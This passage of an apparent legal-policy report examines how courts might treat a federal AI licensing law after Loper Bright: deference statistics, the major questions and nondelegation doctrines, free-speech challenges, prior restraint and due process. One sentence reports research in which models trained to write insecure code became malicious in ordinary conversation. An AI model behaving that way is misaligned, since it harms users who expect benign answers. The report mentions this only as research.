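Of the two House bills, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover this model under its initial threshold. The Under Secretary could not lower the FRONTIER Act's threshold to reach it.

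### How often agencies win

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017) is the largest study of federal appeals court decisions under *Chevron*. It covers published decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron* and reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. The courts upheld 71% of the 1,558 interpretations in those decisions. Agencies won much more often when the court applied *Chevron* than when it gave them only *Skidmore* respect or no deference. Most of the advantage came from *Chevron*'s second step. Agencies won 93.8% of the time when a court reached that step, but only 39.0% when it decided at the first step that Congress had already answered the question.

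The most detailed count since *Loper Bright* is *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), which covers 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months. It counts a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's interpretation, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that generally supports regulation.

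| Study | Type of review | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Walker, 2003–2013 | *Chevron* deference | 77.4% |
| | Skidmore respect | 56.0% |
| | No deference | 38.5% |
| Goodwin and Holm, 2024–2025 | All cases | 52 of 91 (57%) |
| | Court followed an earlier *Chevron* precedent | 5 of 5 |
| | Court found the statute unambiguous | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| | Court found that the statute gave the agency discretion | 16 of 18 (89%) |
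| | Court chose the best reading itself | 27 of 49 (55%) |

The 16 wins out of 18 are encouraging for anyone who wants to write an AI licensing law with express delegations. But the sample is small, and each judge decided both whether the statute gave the agency discretion and whether the agency should win. A judge who already agreed with the agency may have been readier to find discretion, and one who disagreed may have been readier to call the statute unambiguous. The wording of the statute therefore does not explain the whole gap between 89% and 21%.

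*Skidmore* respect made no visible difference in the 49 cases in which courts chose the best reading themselves. Agencies won eight of the 15 cases in which courts considered it and 19 of the other 34. In a few cases, a court used the *Skidmore* factors against the agency, for instance because the agency had departed from its past practice.

New rules did far worse in an earlier review, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025), which covered the first six months after the decision. It examined 111 federal appeals court decisions and 121 district court decisions that discussed *Loper Bright* seriously. These courts struck down new agency rules almost 84% of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60% of the time. The first figure looks worrying for an AI commission, which would have to start by writing new rules, though Craig thinks courts would probably have overturned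 many of these rules even under *Chevron*. Several courts also reviewed the same rules, including one on whether a ban on sex discrimination in education covers gender identity, so a few controversial rules can have a large influence on the count.

Government lawyers report less change, though their side benefits from that impression. Lindsay Clayton, a tax litigator at the Justice Department, described agency win rates as "pretty consistent", according to Thomson Reuters. A department attorney also said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*).

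Mulvey and Pepson reviewed the Supreme Court's decisions from the term that began in October 2024, but did not calculate a win rate. Both work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, and Mulvey represented the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*. They found that the justices used ordinary methods of interpretation and gave weight to an agency's past practice mainly when it was early and consistent. This supports the advice to publish interpretations soon after the law passes.

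### Why win rates do not measure the effect of deference

The 77% figure covers only cases in which a court chose to apply *Chevron*, while the 57% figure covers every kind of case in the newer study, so the 20-point difference between them does not measure the effect of *Loper Bright*. Courts also chose when to apply *Chevron* based partly on how the agency had acted. Barnett and Walker found that courts applied it to 92% of interpretations in rules that had gone through public comment, but to only 45% of informal ones. The cases without deference therefore included a larger share of interpretations that agencies had reached with less care. This may help explain why agencies won only 38.5% of those cases before 2024 but 55% of the cases in which courts chose the best reading after *Loper Bright*.

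Agencies also adapt to the courts. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, explains this with a simple model. An agency chooses how boldly to interpret a statute on a scale *x* from 0 to 1. Each judge has a limit on that scale and rejects anything bolder. If the judges' limits are spread evenly and the agency does not know which judge it will get, it wins with probability 1 − *x*. The agency wants an interpretation that is bold but survives, so it maximises *x*(1 − *x*). It therefore chooses *x* = 0.5 and wins half its cases.

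Now suppose deference raises every judge's limit by 0.2. If the agency kept the same interpretation, it would win 70% of the time. But it does better with a bolder one, because *x*(1.2 − *x*) is highest at *x* = 0.6, where the agency wins 60% of the time. A researcher who looked only at win rates would see a rise of 10 points, although deference would have added 20 if the agency had kept its interpretation.

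Conversely, when courts withdraw deference, agencies become more cautious, and their win rate partly recovers even though they have lost power. An AI commission could have an excellent record in court because it never tried to regulate a borderline model. Agencies wrote many of the rules in Craig's study while they could still hope for *Chevron* deference, so those rules may have been bolder than the ones they would write today.

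Companies that expect a court to defer to the agency may not sue unless they have an unusually strong case. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024), a research centre at New York University's law school, examined all 1,870 major federal rules issued from 1996 to 2023 and found that most never faced a lawsuit, so court statistics leave them out. Judges and governments also change over time. Goodwin and Holm's 14-month period includes the start of the second Trump administration, which had its own priorities for which rules to defend.

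Stiglitz tried to allow for some of these problems over a much longer period. He used language models to search about 500,000 published federal decisions going back to 1875 and found roughly 28,000 that involved an agency's reading of a statute. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the courts' official approach became more deferential, even after *Chevron*. He suspects that most judges tend to defer whatever the doctrine is because they lack the time to redo an agency's work, and that in the few cases they care about, they can usually find a way to reach the result they want.

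If he is right, the average case is a poor guide to AI licensing. A leading company would hire expert lawyers if a commission refused to let it release its newest model, and the judge would examine the case closely. The exact wording of the statute would still matter, but so would the judge's view of the commission's case.

### Does Loper Bright cripple AI regulation?

The claim is most convincing when an agency has to rely on an old statute. Craig worries about agencies applying twentieth-century laws to twenty-first-century problems. If an agency claimed that a general consumer protection law let it license AI models, it could no longer win by showing that its reading was reasonable. It would have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one, even though Congress wrote the law for other purposes, and it would probably face the major questions doctrine too.

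A new statute would be in a much better position, because Congress could say that releasing certain models requires a licence, set an initial threshold and let the commission adjust it. A court would then not need *Chevron* to find that the commission had these powers. Most of the commission's work would be testing models, predicting harm and choosing safeguards, and courts would apply the APA's deferential tests to much of it. In that sense, the reply that a well-drafted AI law barely depends on *Chevron* is largely right.

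Still, Congress can expressly delegate only the questions it knows about, whereas *Chevron* also covered gaps that nobody had noticed. Suppose the law requires a licence to "release" a model, and a developer sells one that keeps learning from its users and after six months can do things the commission never tested. Whether the developer has released a new model is a legal question that the drafters may not have considered. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the commission define "release" and other important terms. However, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation warns that judges could use such delegations to bring back something close to *Chevron*. Judges who share that concern may read the delegations narrowly.

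*Loper Bright* may do more to hinder a licensing law before it passes than afterwards. As Kagan pointed out, Congress sometimes leaves a term vague because neither side has enough votes to settle it, and both would rather risk letting the agency decide. Senators who disagreed about where to set a threshold for AI models could once have written "frontier model" without defining it and expected the agency to choose. Today they would be leaving the choice to a judge. To give it to the agency, they would have to say so explicitly, and opponents of a powerful regulator would have a specific clause to vote against.

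## Test for major questions and excessive delegation

Congress can keep decisions about AI models away from judges by expressly giving those decisions to an agency, but two doctrines limit this approach. Under the major questions doctrine, a court asks whether Congress clearly granted the power the agency is using. Under the nondelegation doctrine, it asks whether the Constitution allowed Congress to grant that power in such open-ended terms.

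A developer could raise both major questions and excessive delegation in one lawsuit, but the two arguments lead to different results. If an agency loses on major questions, the statute survives and Congress can pass a clearer one. If a statute delegates too much, it is unconstitutional, and no agency can refuse a licence under it until Congress has made more of the decisions itself.

### From cigarettes to student loans

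In 1996 the FDA announced that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, so its ordinary powers covered tobacco. The statute's definitions allowed that reading, but the Supreme Court rejected it in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The agency had denied for decades that it had this power, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on the assumption that it did not. The justices added that they hesitated to believe Congress had meant to grant a power of such economic and political significance.

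In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court turned that hesitation into an explicit rule, the major questions doctrine. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". Under the agency's 2015 plan, coal plants would have had to cut their output or pay for cleaner generation elsewhere. The Court accepted that "system" could cover this if read literally, but held that an agency claiming so much power over the economy needs clear authorisation from Congress. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had chosen broad words on purpose.

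In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court applied the doctrine to an emergency law that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student loans. The Biden administration had used the law to cancel about $430 billion of debt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained the result with the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. The instruction literally covers the trip, but most people would expect the parent to have mentioned a trip that big.

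Agencies do not always lose, and they are safer when a new rule resembles what they already do. On the same day in January 2022, the Court blocked a workplace safety agency rule that would have required 84 million workers to be vaccinated or tested for Covid-19, and allowed a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals that take federal health funding. The health department had long set infection-control conditions for those hospitals, but the workplace agency had never required anyone to be vaccinated.

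### The tariff case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the Act lets him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump relied on those two words to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. In February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

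The six justices in the majority agreed that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, and that when Congress hands over power to set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and attaches limits, such as a cap of 15% for 150 days. Only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | View of the major questions doctrine in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the President has no clear authorisation |
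| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | It is unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The Act is clear enough to satisfy it, and it does not apply to foreign affairs anyway |

Chief Justice Roberts stressed that no president had used the Act for tariffs in almost fifty years, and that the sums were far larger than in earlier cases. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion. He especially emphasized that taxation is a core power of Congress.

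Even the justices who accept the doctrine disagree about what it is. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a safeguard for Congress's power, and Barrett understood him to require that Congress speak precisely whenever it gives away a major power. Barrett treats it only as a common-sense way of reading statutes, in which less obvious clues can be enough to show that Congress granted the power. Reason (2026) noted that four separate opinions embrace the doctrine in different ways. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the legal implications will take years to work out.

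The government had asked for an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts refused, quoting a 1952 opinion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 Act are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his opinion, but a majority had already rejected almost the same argument in *Nebraska*. A president who declared an AI emergency therefore could not expect courts to read an old statute more generously because of it.

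The doctrine's application to foreign affairs is less settled. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the Court had never applied it to a foreign affairs statute, because Congress usually means to give presidents wide latitude there. Roberts's reply dealt mainly with tariffs. He said that a president has no peacetime tariff power of his own, and he expressly left other powers aside. According to Kavanaugh, Gorsuch accepts that the doctrine often does not apply where the President has independent constitutional authority. The government would therefore have a better chance of defending a limit on foreign access to a model than a requirement to get a licence before selling it to Americans.

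### How much can Congress hand over?

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but no statute can settle every detail. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has therefore let Congress delegate decisions to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 1935 the Court struck down parts of a law that failed this test, including a provision that let the President ban certain shipments of oil between states without specifying when. It has not struck down a delegation to a government agency on this ground since. It upheld a law that told a regulator to license broadcasters in the "public interest", and another that told the EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

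Opponents of broad delegation hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would change this. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no maximum, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works out the rate each quarter. In early 2022 it was 25.2% of the revenue subject to the charge. A federal appeals court found the scheme unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three.

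Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had stayed within them. The statute required the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, meaning no more or less than the subsidies cost. It also named the beneficiaries and required the subsidised services to be essential, widely used and affordable. The challengers wanted a numerical limit. Kagan replied that, under their approach, a law allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would be valid even though that limit is too high to constrain the agency.

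Kagan also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions will affect the whole national economy than when they concern a narrow technical point. Kavanaugh, concurring, and Gorsuch, dissenting, made the same point, and the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that lower courts may develop it. Regulating frontier AI is much closer to a decision about the whole economy than to defining a grain elevator, the Court's example of a small question.

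The case also affects schemes that rely on private auditors. A private company calculates the figures behind the telecommunications charge, and the challengers argued that the FCC had given it government power. The majority disagreed because the FCC appoints the company's board, can revise its figures and makes the final decision. An AI agency could similarly let outside auditors test models and recommend a decision. If the auditors could refuse a licence themselves, a developer would have a much stronger constitutional argument against the scheme. Justice Jackson, however, doubts that a separate rule against delegating power to private bodies has any basis in the Constitution's text.

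Kavanaugh joined the majority, and his concurrence shows why he is comfortable with a lenient test. He thinks that the end of *Chevron* and the major questions doctrine already restrain agencies, and that Congress needs even more room to delegate on national security. He was more worried about independent agencies, whose heads a president could not freely dismiss. He suggested that they might have to submit their rules to Congress for approval, which The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* called a "bombshell suggestion". His proposal matters less now because in June 2026 the Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports.

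Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, would have struck down the telecommunications charge, which leaves the stricter approach two votes short of a majority. In the tariff case, Thomas added that the nondelegation doctrine covers only rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property. That view would let Congress delegate much of its power over foreign trade, but it would probably not help an AI licensing law, which would stop American companies from selling their own products at home.

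### Licensing under an old statute

Suppose a consumer protection agency enforces a decades-old law against "unfair" business practices. It issues a rule that makes it unfair to release a frontier model without the agency's approval, and a developer sues.

The developer has a strong major questions argument. "Unfair" could literally cover the release of a dangerous product, just as "system" could cover a national shift away from coal. But the agency has never used this law to license a technology, and the rule would give it control over one of the country's most valuable industries. When Congress wants companies to get permission first, as with nuclear reactors and new drugs, it says so and sets out a procedure. Members of Congress have also proposed AI licensing several times, but Congress has not passed it. In *West Virginia*, the Court counted a similar record of failed bills against the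 EPA.

The agency would answer that Congress chose the word "unfair" because it could not list every abuse in advance. Kagan accepted similar arguments in earlier dissents. However, six of the nine justices who decided the tariff case, including the three who voted for the President, accept the major questions doctrine for domestic statutes. Kagan might not vote for the agency either, since she considers whether a measure falls within an agency's usual field, and consumer protection officials do not usually judge whether a product could help someone make a pathogen.

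The developer would use nondelegation only to support its main argument, so it would not have to prove the old law unconstitutional. It could argue that if "unfair" stretched this far, the agency could license any industry it liked, and that the court should read the word more narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem. Under the narrower reading, the agency could still sue a developer for lying to customers about its safety tests, because it has always brought cases of that kind.

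### Are existing powers enough?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion about federal law in general. They argue that "approval regulation", their term for licensing the training or release of models, needs new legislation. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with dangers from AI. They consider approval regulation sound policy, so it would suit them if an agency could introduce it under existing law.

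They begin with the major questions doctrine. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and they have "no doubt" that courts would treat AI regulation as a major question. They then review the obvious sources of authority. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither can restrict a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but cannot enforce them.

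The most promising candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden invoked in his 2023 executive order on AI. The Act lets a president put government orders ahead of others, stop people hoarding scarce materials and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher argue that these powers exist to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. Advanced chips might count as scarce, but anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them without limit. The power to demand information might support a duty to report large training runs, but that duty would not stop a company from releasing a model.

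Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Mark and Scher concede. This is weak evidence that existing powers are enough for licensing, because the order required large developers to report to the government but not to wait for its consent. A company has much more reason to sue when it cannot sell its product.

A better argument is that courts have sometimes found large powers in general words. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a president who could "adjust the imports" of a product could charge licence fees on imported oil. Roberts distinguished that case in 2026 because the statute in it also let the President take whatever action he deemed necessary, and mentioned duties nearby. An old law with equally broad wording might therefore support broader powers than Mark and Scher allow, particularly if Barrett's milder version of the major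 questions doctrine prevails.

Existing law also reaches further when a transaction has a foreign element. The emergency powers act in the tariff case does not mention taxes, but it lets a president "prevent or prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, including through licences. The Commerce Department's 2026 action against Anthropic relied on export control law. Neither law clearly covers an American company that sells a model only to American customers.

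Existing powers therefore suffice for reporting duties, particular uses of AI and many foreign transactions. Mark and Scher are right that they don't support a general duty to get permission before releasing a model domestically, and the tariff decision, which came five months after their paper, strengthens their case. They had also suggested that emergency law might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Such restrictions now look legally safer if the emergency statute names them than if an administration has to infer them.

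Mark and Scher also warn that a new grant of power would not be enough by itself. White House review of an important rule can take 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards. With a 60-day comment period, that makes eight months, not counting time to draft the rule or get approval for collecting information from companies. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process. The exemptions would let the agency act faster, but they would also remove some of the explanation and outside criticism that help a rule survive arbitrary-and-capricious review.

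### A new statute about "unacceptable risk"

Suppose Congress does pass a licensing law, and its core reads: "No person may release advanced AI, as defined by the Secretary, without a permit. The Secretary shall refuse a permit for any system that poses an unacceptable risk."

The major questions argument is weak here because Congress has plainly decided that a department should license AI. Mark and Scher note that the doctrine does not require a statute to spell out every policy, so long as the policies clearly fall within the power granted. The argument would be stronger if the Secretary defined "advanced AI" to include every spam filter, or refused a permit because a model might put accountants out of work. A developer could then argue that Congress had not clearly authorised anything so far-reaching.

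Nondelegation is the developer's better argument. The law does not say what makes AI advanced, which risks count or how much risk is acceptable. Many valid statutes tell an agency to define a term, but the rest of the law usually limits how the agency can define it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can define a "substantial safety hazard" only for the facilities and materials it oversees, whereas the Secretary could decide how much of the software industry needs a permit. A court would also struggle to say when the Secretary had broken the law, since the Secretary could justify almost any refusal by finding some risk unacceptable. The telecommunications statute limited the agency's discretion much more, and the Court upheld it partly for that reason.

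The government would reply that "unacceptable risk" is no vaguer than the "public interest" standard for broadcast licences. It would also use the rest of the Act to narrow the phrase. If the Act opened with findings about biological weapons and cyberattacks, for example, a court could read "risk" to mean dangers of that kind. The government would also stress national security, where Kavanaugh favours a lenient test. Given the Court's record since 1935, the government would probably win, but the delegation would be one of the broadest in modern law, and three justices already want a stricter test.

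Congress could remove most of this danger with a few more lines. It could define "advanced AI" by a threshold and set conditions for changing it. It could define an unacceptable risk as a substantial chance of mass casualties or of severe damage to critical infrastructure, after taking the developer's safeguards into account. The Secretary would still have to judge what counts as substantial, but a court could check whether a refusal was based on one of those harms. The drawback is that the Secretary could not refuse a permit over a danger that Congress had failed to foresee.

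## Test against companies' constitutional rights

A developer that cannot show the agency exceeded its powers could still challenge its decision under the Constitution. It could argue that refusing a licence censored its speech, that it had no fair chance to answer the evidence, or that it could not be fined without a jury trial. Congress cannot defeat these claims by defining the agency's powers more clearly, because the Constitution limits Congress too.

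### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", so a developer must first persuade a court that releasing a model involves speech. Developers often begin with *Bernstein*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish the code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that source code is speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas. The panel also ruled that the licensing rules were unlawful.

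*Bernstein* is a weak precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code. Other appeals courts later agreed that code can be expressive but let the government regulate what the code does. In 2001, for example, one upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

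Mark and Scher expect courts to protect an AI model's training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine. They acknowledge the objection that weights, unlike the foundations of a building, exist to produce language, so their function may be inseparable from expression.

Developers have a better argument about outputs. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) bases it on two rights. The first is Americans' right to receive information whatever its source, which the Supreme Court has applied even to foreign propaganda. The second is AI companies' right to make editorial choices, as they do when they select training data and design guardrails. For the second, Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show. However, the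 Court sent both cases in *Moody* back to the lower courts without a final ruling on the state laws at issue, and Justice Barrett wondered whether the same protection applies when a company leaves those choices to an AI tool.

EFF, a digital rights group, warns that if the First Amendment did not protect chatbot outputs, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Sceptics reply that speech needs a speaker. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes how one plaintiff cited an old case in which judges held that Blackie, a talking cat, was not a person and had no right to free speech.

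In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiff was the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 the federal judge let most of her claims proceed. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. *The Listener’s First Amendment* contrasts *Garcia* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to a false statement by ChatGPT, as if a publisher had made it.

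Neither ruling settles whether an AI commission would be licensing speech. The users' claim seems hardest to dismiss, since people use models to write and to learn, and refusing a licence would keep a model from all of them. Their claim is weaker against a licence for training, because nobody can use the model yet. Still, the Supreme Court has protected some of the means of producing speech. In 1983, it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

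### The government may not need to win that point

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, although about 170 million Americans used it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The government's main justification was that China could collect data on Americans, a concern unrelated to what users said. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It also gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security.

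The government's best answer to a speech challenge would likewise be that a licence concerns what a model can do, such as breaking into computer networks, and not the opinions it expresses. This answer works well for a model that carries out cyberattacks by itself, but less well for one that explains how to make a pathogen, because the danger then lies in the content of the explanation. Mark and Scher think a court might well treat tests for such explanations as content-based regulation. The restriction would then face strict scrutiny, meaning the commission would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

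Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether the refusal was narrowly tailored. A developer might argue that the commission could have required a filter on biological questions instead of blocking the entire model. The commission would need evidence that users could remove the filter, which is easier to show if anyone can download the model's weights. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test but still upheld a ban on training listed terrorist groups, even in peaceful uses of international law. A commission that refused to license a model because it helped with biological weapons would have stronger facts than the government had in *Holder*.

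The commission would have a much weaker case if it refused to license a model for being politically biased. Safety requirements could also affect a model's political answers unintentionally, since safety training sometimes changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher mention research in which training models to write insecure code made some of them malicious in ordinary conversation, and other studies link safety training to political slant. A developer could argue that by demanding safer answers about pathogens, the commission was also changing what the developer's model said about elections.

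If disclosure rules replaced licences, companies could still raise First Amendment objections to being made to speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) call California an early test case for such objections.

### When permission becomes a prior restraint

Courts are far more suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops publication in advance, than of a law that punishes someone after they publish. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure had to threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court could block it. In 1979, a federal judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

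Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint, since the official may say yes. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, a cinema owner in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that they would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the system lacked three safeguards:

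1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period.
2. A court must be able to give a final ruling promptly.
3. The censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.

A licensing official also needs clear standards, because unlimited power to refuse licences invites censorship. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court let a newspaper challenge a licensing law of this kind without first applying for a licence. An AI developer might therefore be able to sue the day a vague licensing law took effect.

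The government's best answer is *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in parks. The permit rules did not depend on what people said at the gatherings, so the Supreme Court held that the city did not have to provide *Freedman*'s safeguards. Mark and Scher think approval of AI models could be treated similarly if the tests were content-neutral. They also believe a licensing law could include the safeguards anyway. That would be prudent, since a law written on the assumption that *Thomas* applies could fail completely if a court applied *Freedman* instead.

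Clear standards may be harder to set than deadlines. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found that a framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 never defined "severe risk", although several of its main duties depended on the term. Researchers also lack agreed ways to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Even if the statute listed the harms that count, the commission would still need tests that a judge could understand.

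### A 45-day review, with three endings

Suppose a law forbids the release of a frontier model while the commission reviews it for up to 45 days. A developer submits its model on March 1, and the commission has not decided by April 15. Whether the law satisfies *Freedman* depends largely on what happens after that deadline.

If the developer may release the model after 45 days, the restraint has a fixed end, but 45 days is close to the limits courts have set for films and pictures. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before the city went to court. Three years later it read a customs law to require officials to start a court case within 14 days of seizing obscene pictures and to finish it within another 60. The commission could reasonably reply that testing a frontier model takes longer than reviewing a film. A court would probably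 accept 45 days for testing, as long as the developer could get a prompt ruling on any refusal.

The law might instead set a 45-day deadline but not say what happens if the commission misses it. The developer would still need a licence, so it would have to ask a court to order a decision, which could take months. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against a licensing requirement with a similar defect. Dallas gave its police chief 30 days to approve licences for sexually oriented businesses, but other officials had to inspect the premises first and had no deadline. Three justices explained that the city could therefore postpone a licence indefinitely. An AI law would have the same weakness if its 45 days began only after the commission declared the application complete.

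In the third version, the commission's silence counts as refusal, and the developer can sue on April 16. A court would probably set the refusal aside because the commission has given no reasons and has not proved anything. If the commission let many applications lapse, developers could argue that the law allowed it to censor without ever making a decision.

A default in favour of release is therefore the safest of the three in court, but it could let dangerous models out. Khan explains that under OpenAI's framework, government evaluators could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The review would therefore restrain developers only to the extent that the evaluators had enough staff to keep up. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation. It would need *Freedman*'s safeguards much more, because the government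 could block or reverse a release.

*Freedman* suggests a compromise. The law could let the commission ask a judge for a short extension before April 15 if it had serious concerns about a model but needed more time. The commission would have to show why the model might be dangerous, and the developer could answer. An understaffed commission could then still keep a worrying model off the market, but it couldn't hold back every model in its queue.

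Of the two House bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act looks easier to challenge, because its sponsors' summary gives no deadline for approving a release. The FRONTIER Act requires no approval for an ordinary release, but a developer could bring a *Freedman* claim against a provisional emergency order, because no court could yet review the evidence behind it.

### Notice, evidence and a hearing

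The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. A licence that a company already holds usually counts as property, but one it has only applied for may not, unless the statute entitles qualified applicants to a licence. If Congress wrote that the commission "shall" license any model that passes listed tests, a developer whose model passed would have a good claim to fair treatment. The claim would be much weaker if Congress left the decision to the commission's judgement. Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible threat to licensing, but advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

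How much process the company must get depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost disability benefits after officials reviewed his file, and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, how much a hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much it would burden the government. It ruled that a chance to submit written evidence beforehand and a full hearing later was enough.

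The same test would probably not entitle an AI developer to a trial before the commission refused it a license. Most of the evidence would be technical and would suit written argument. But the developer could lose a great deal while it waited, and the methods for testing models are new enough that errors are likely. A court would probably want the commission to share its test results and let the developer's engineers respond before the decision became final. The commission could act before hearing from the developer if someone were using a model already on the market to carry out an attack.

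Section 558(c) of the APA also requires an agency to decide a licence application within a reasonable time. Before starting proceedings to suspend or withdraw a licence, the agency must give the holder written notice of the facts that might justify it and a chance to comply. It may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires. A company that applies for renewal in time can usually keep operating under its old licence until the agency decides. This would protect developers if an AI commission issued one-year licences and then fell behind on renewals.

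The safety exception in Section 558(c) gives the government a strong argument, because almost any reason for withdrawing a frontier model's licence would involve public safety. The government would still have to justify using the exception, and the Constitution would apply even where Section 558(c) did not. The FRONTIER Act includes similar protections for emergency orders. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, and each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

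### What if the evidence is secret?

The best precedent for developers is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The federal appeals court in Washington held that even in a national security case, the company was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The ruling gave Ralls a fairer procedure but did not return its wind farms, and the company later settled with the government.

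The court did not require the government to hand over classified evidence. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Suppose the commission told a developer only that its model had "failed a classified evaluation". The developer could not tell whether the evaluators had used the right version of the model, or whether a search engine would have given the same answers. A judge could examine the results in private, but would have no opposing expert to point out any mistakes.

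The government would reply that publishing the test could cause the harm the licence exists to prevent. That risk justifies withholding the questions and answers, but rarely the number of attempts, the comparison group or the general kind of help the model gave. The commission could put those details in an unclassified summary, or show more to company staff with security clearances. Khan warns that using classified expertise to evaluate models would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

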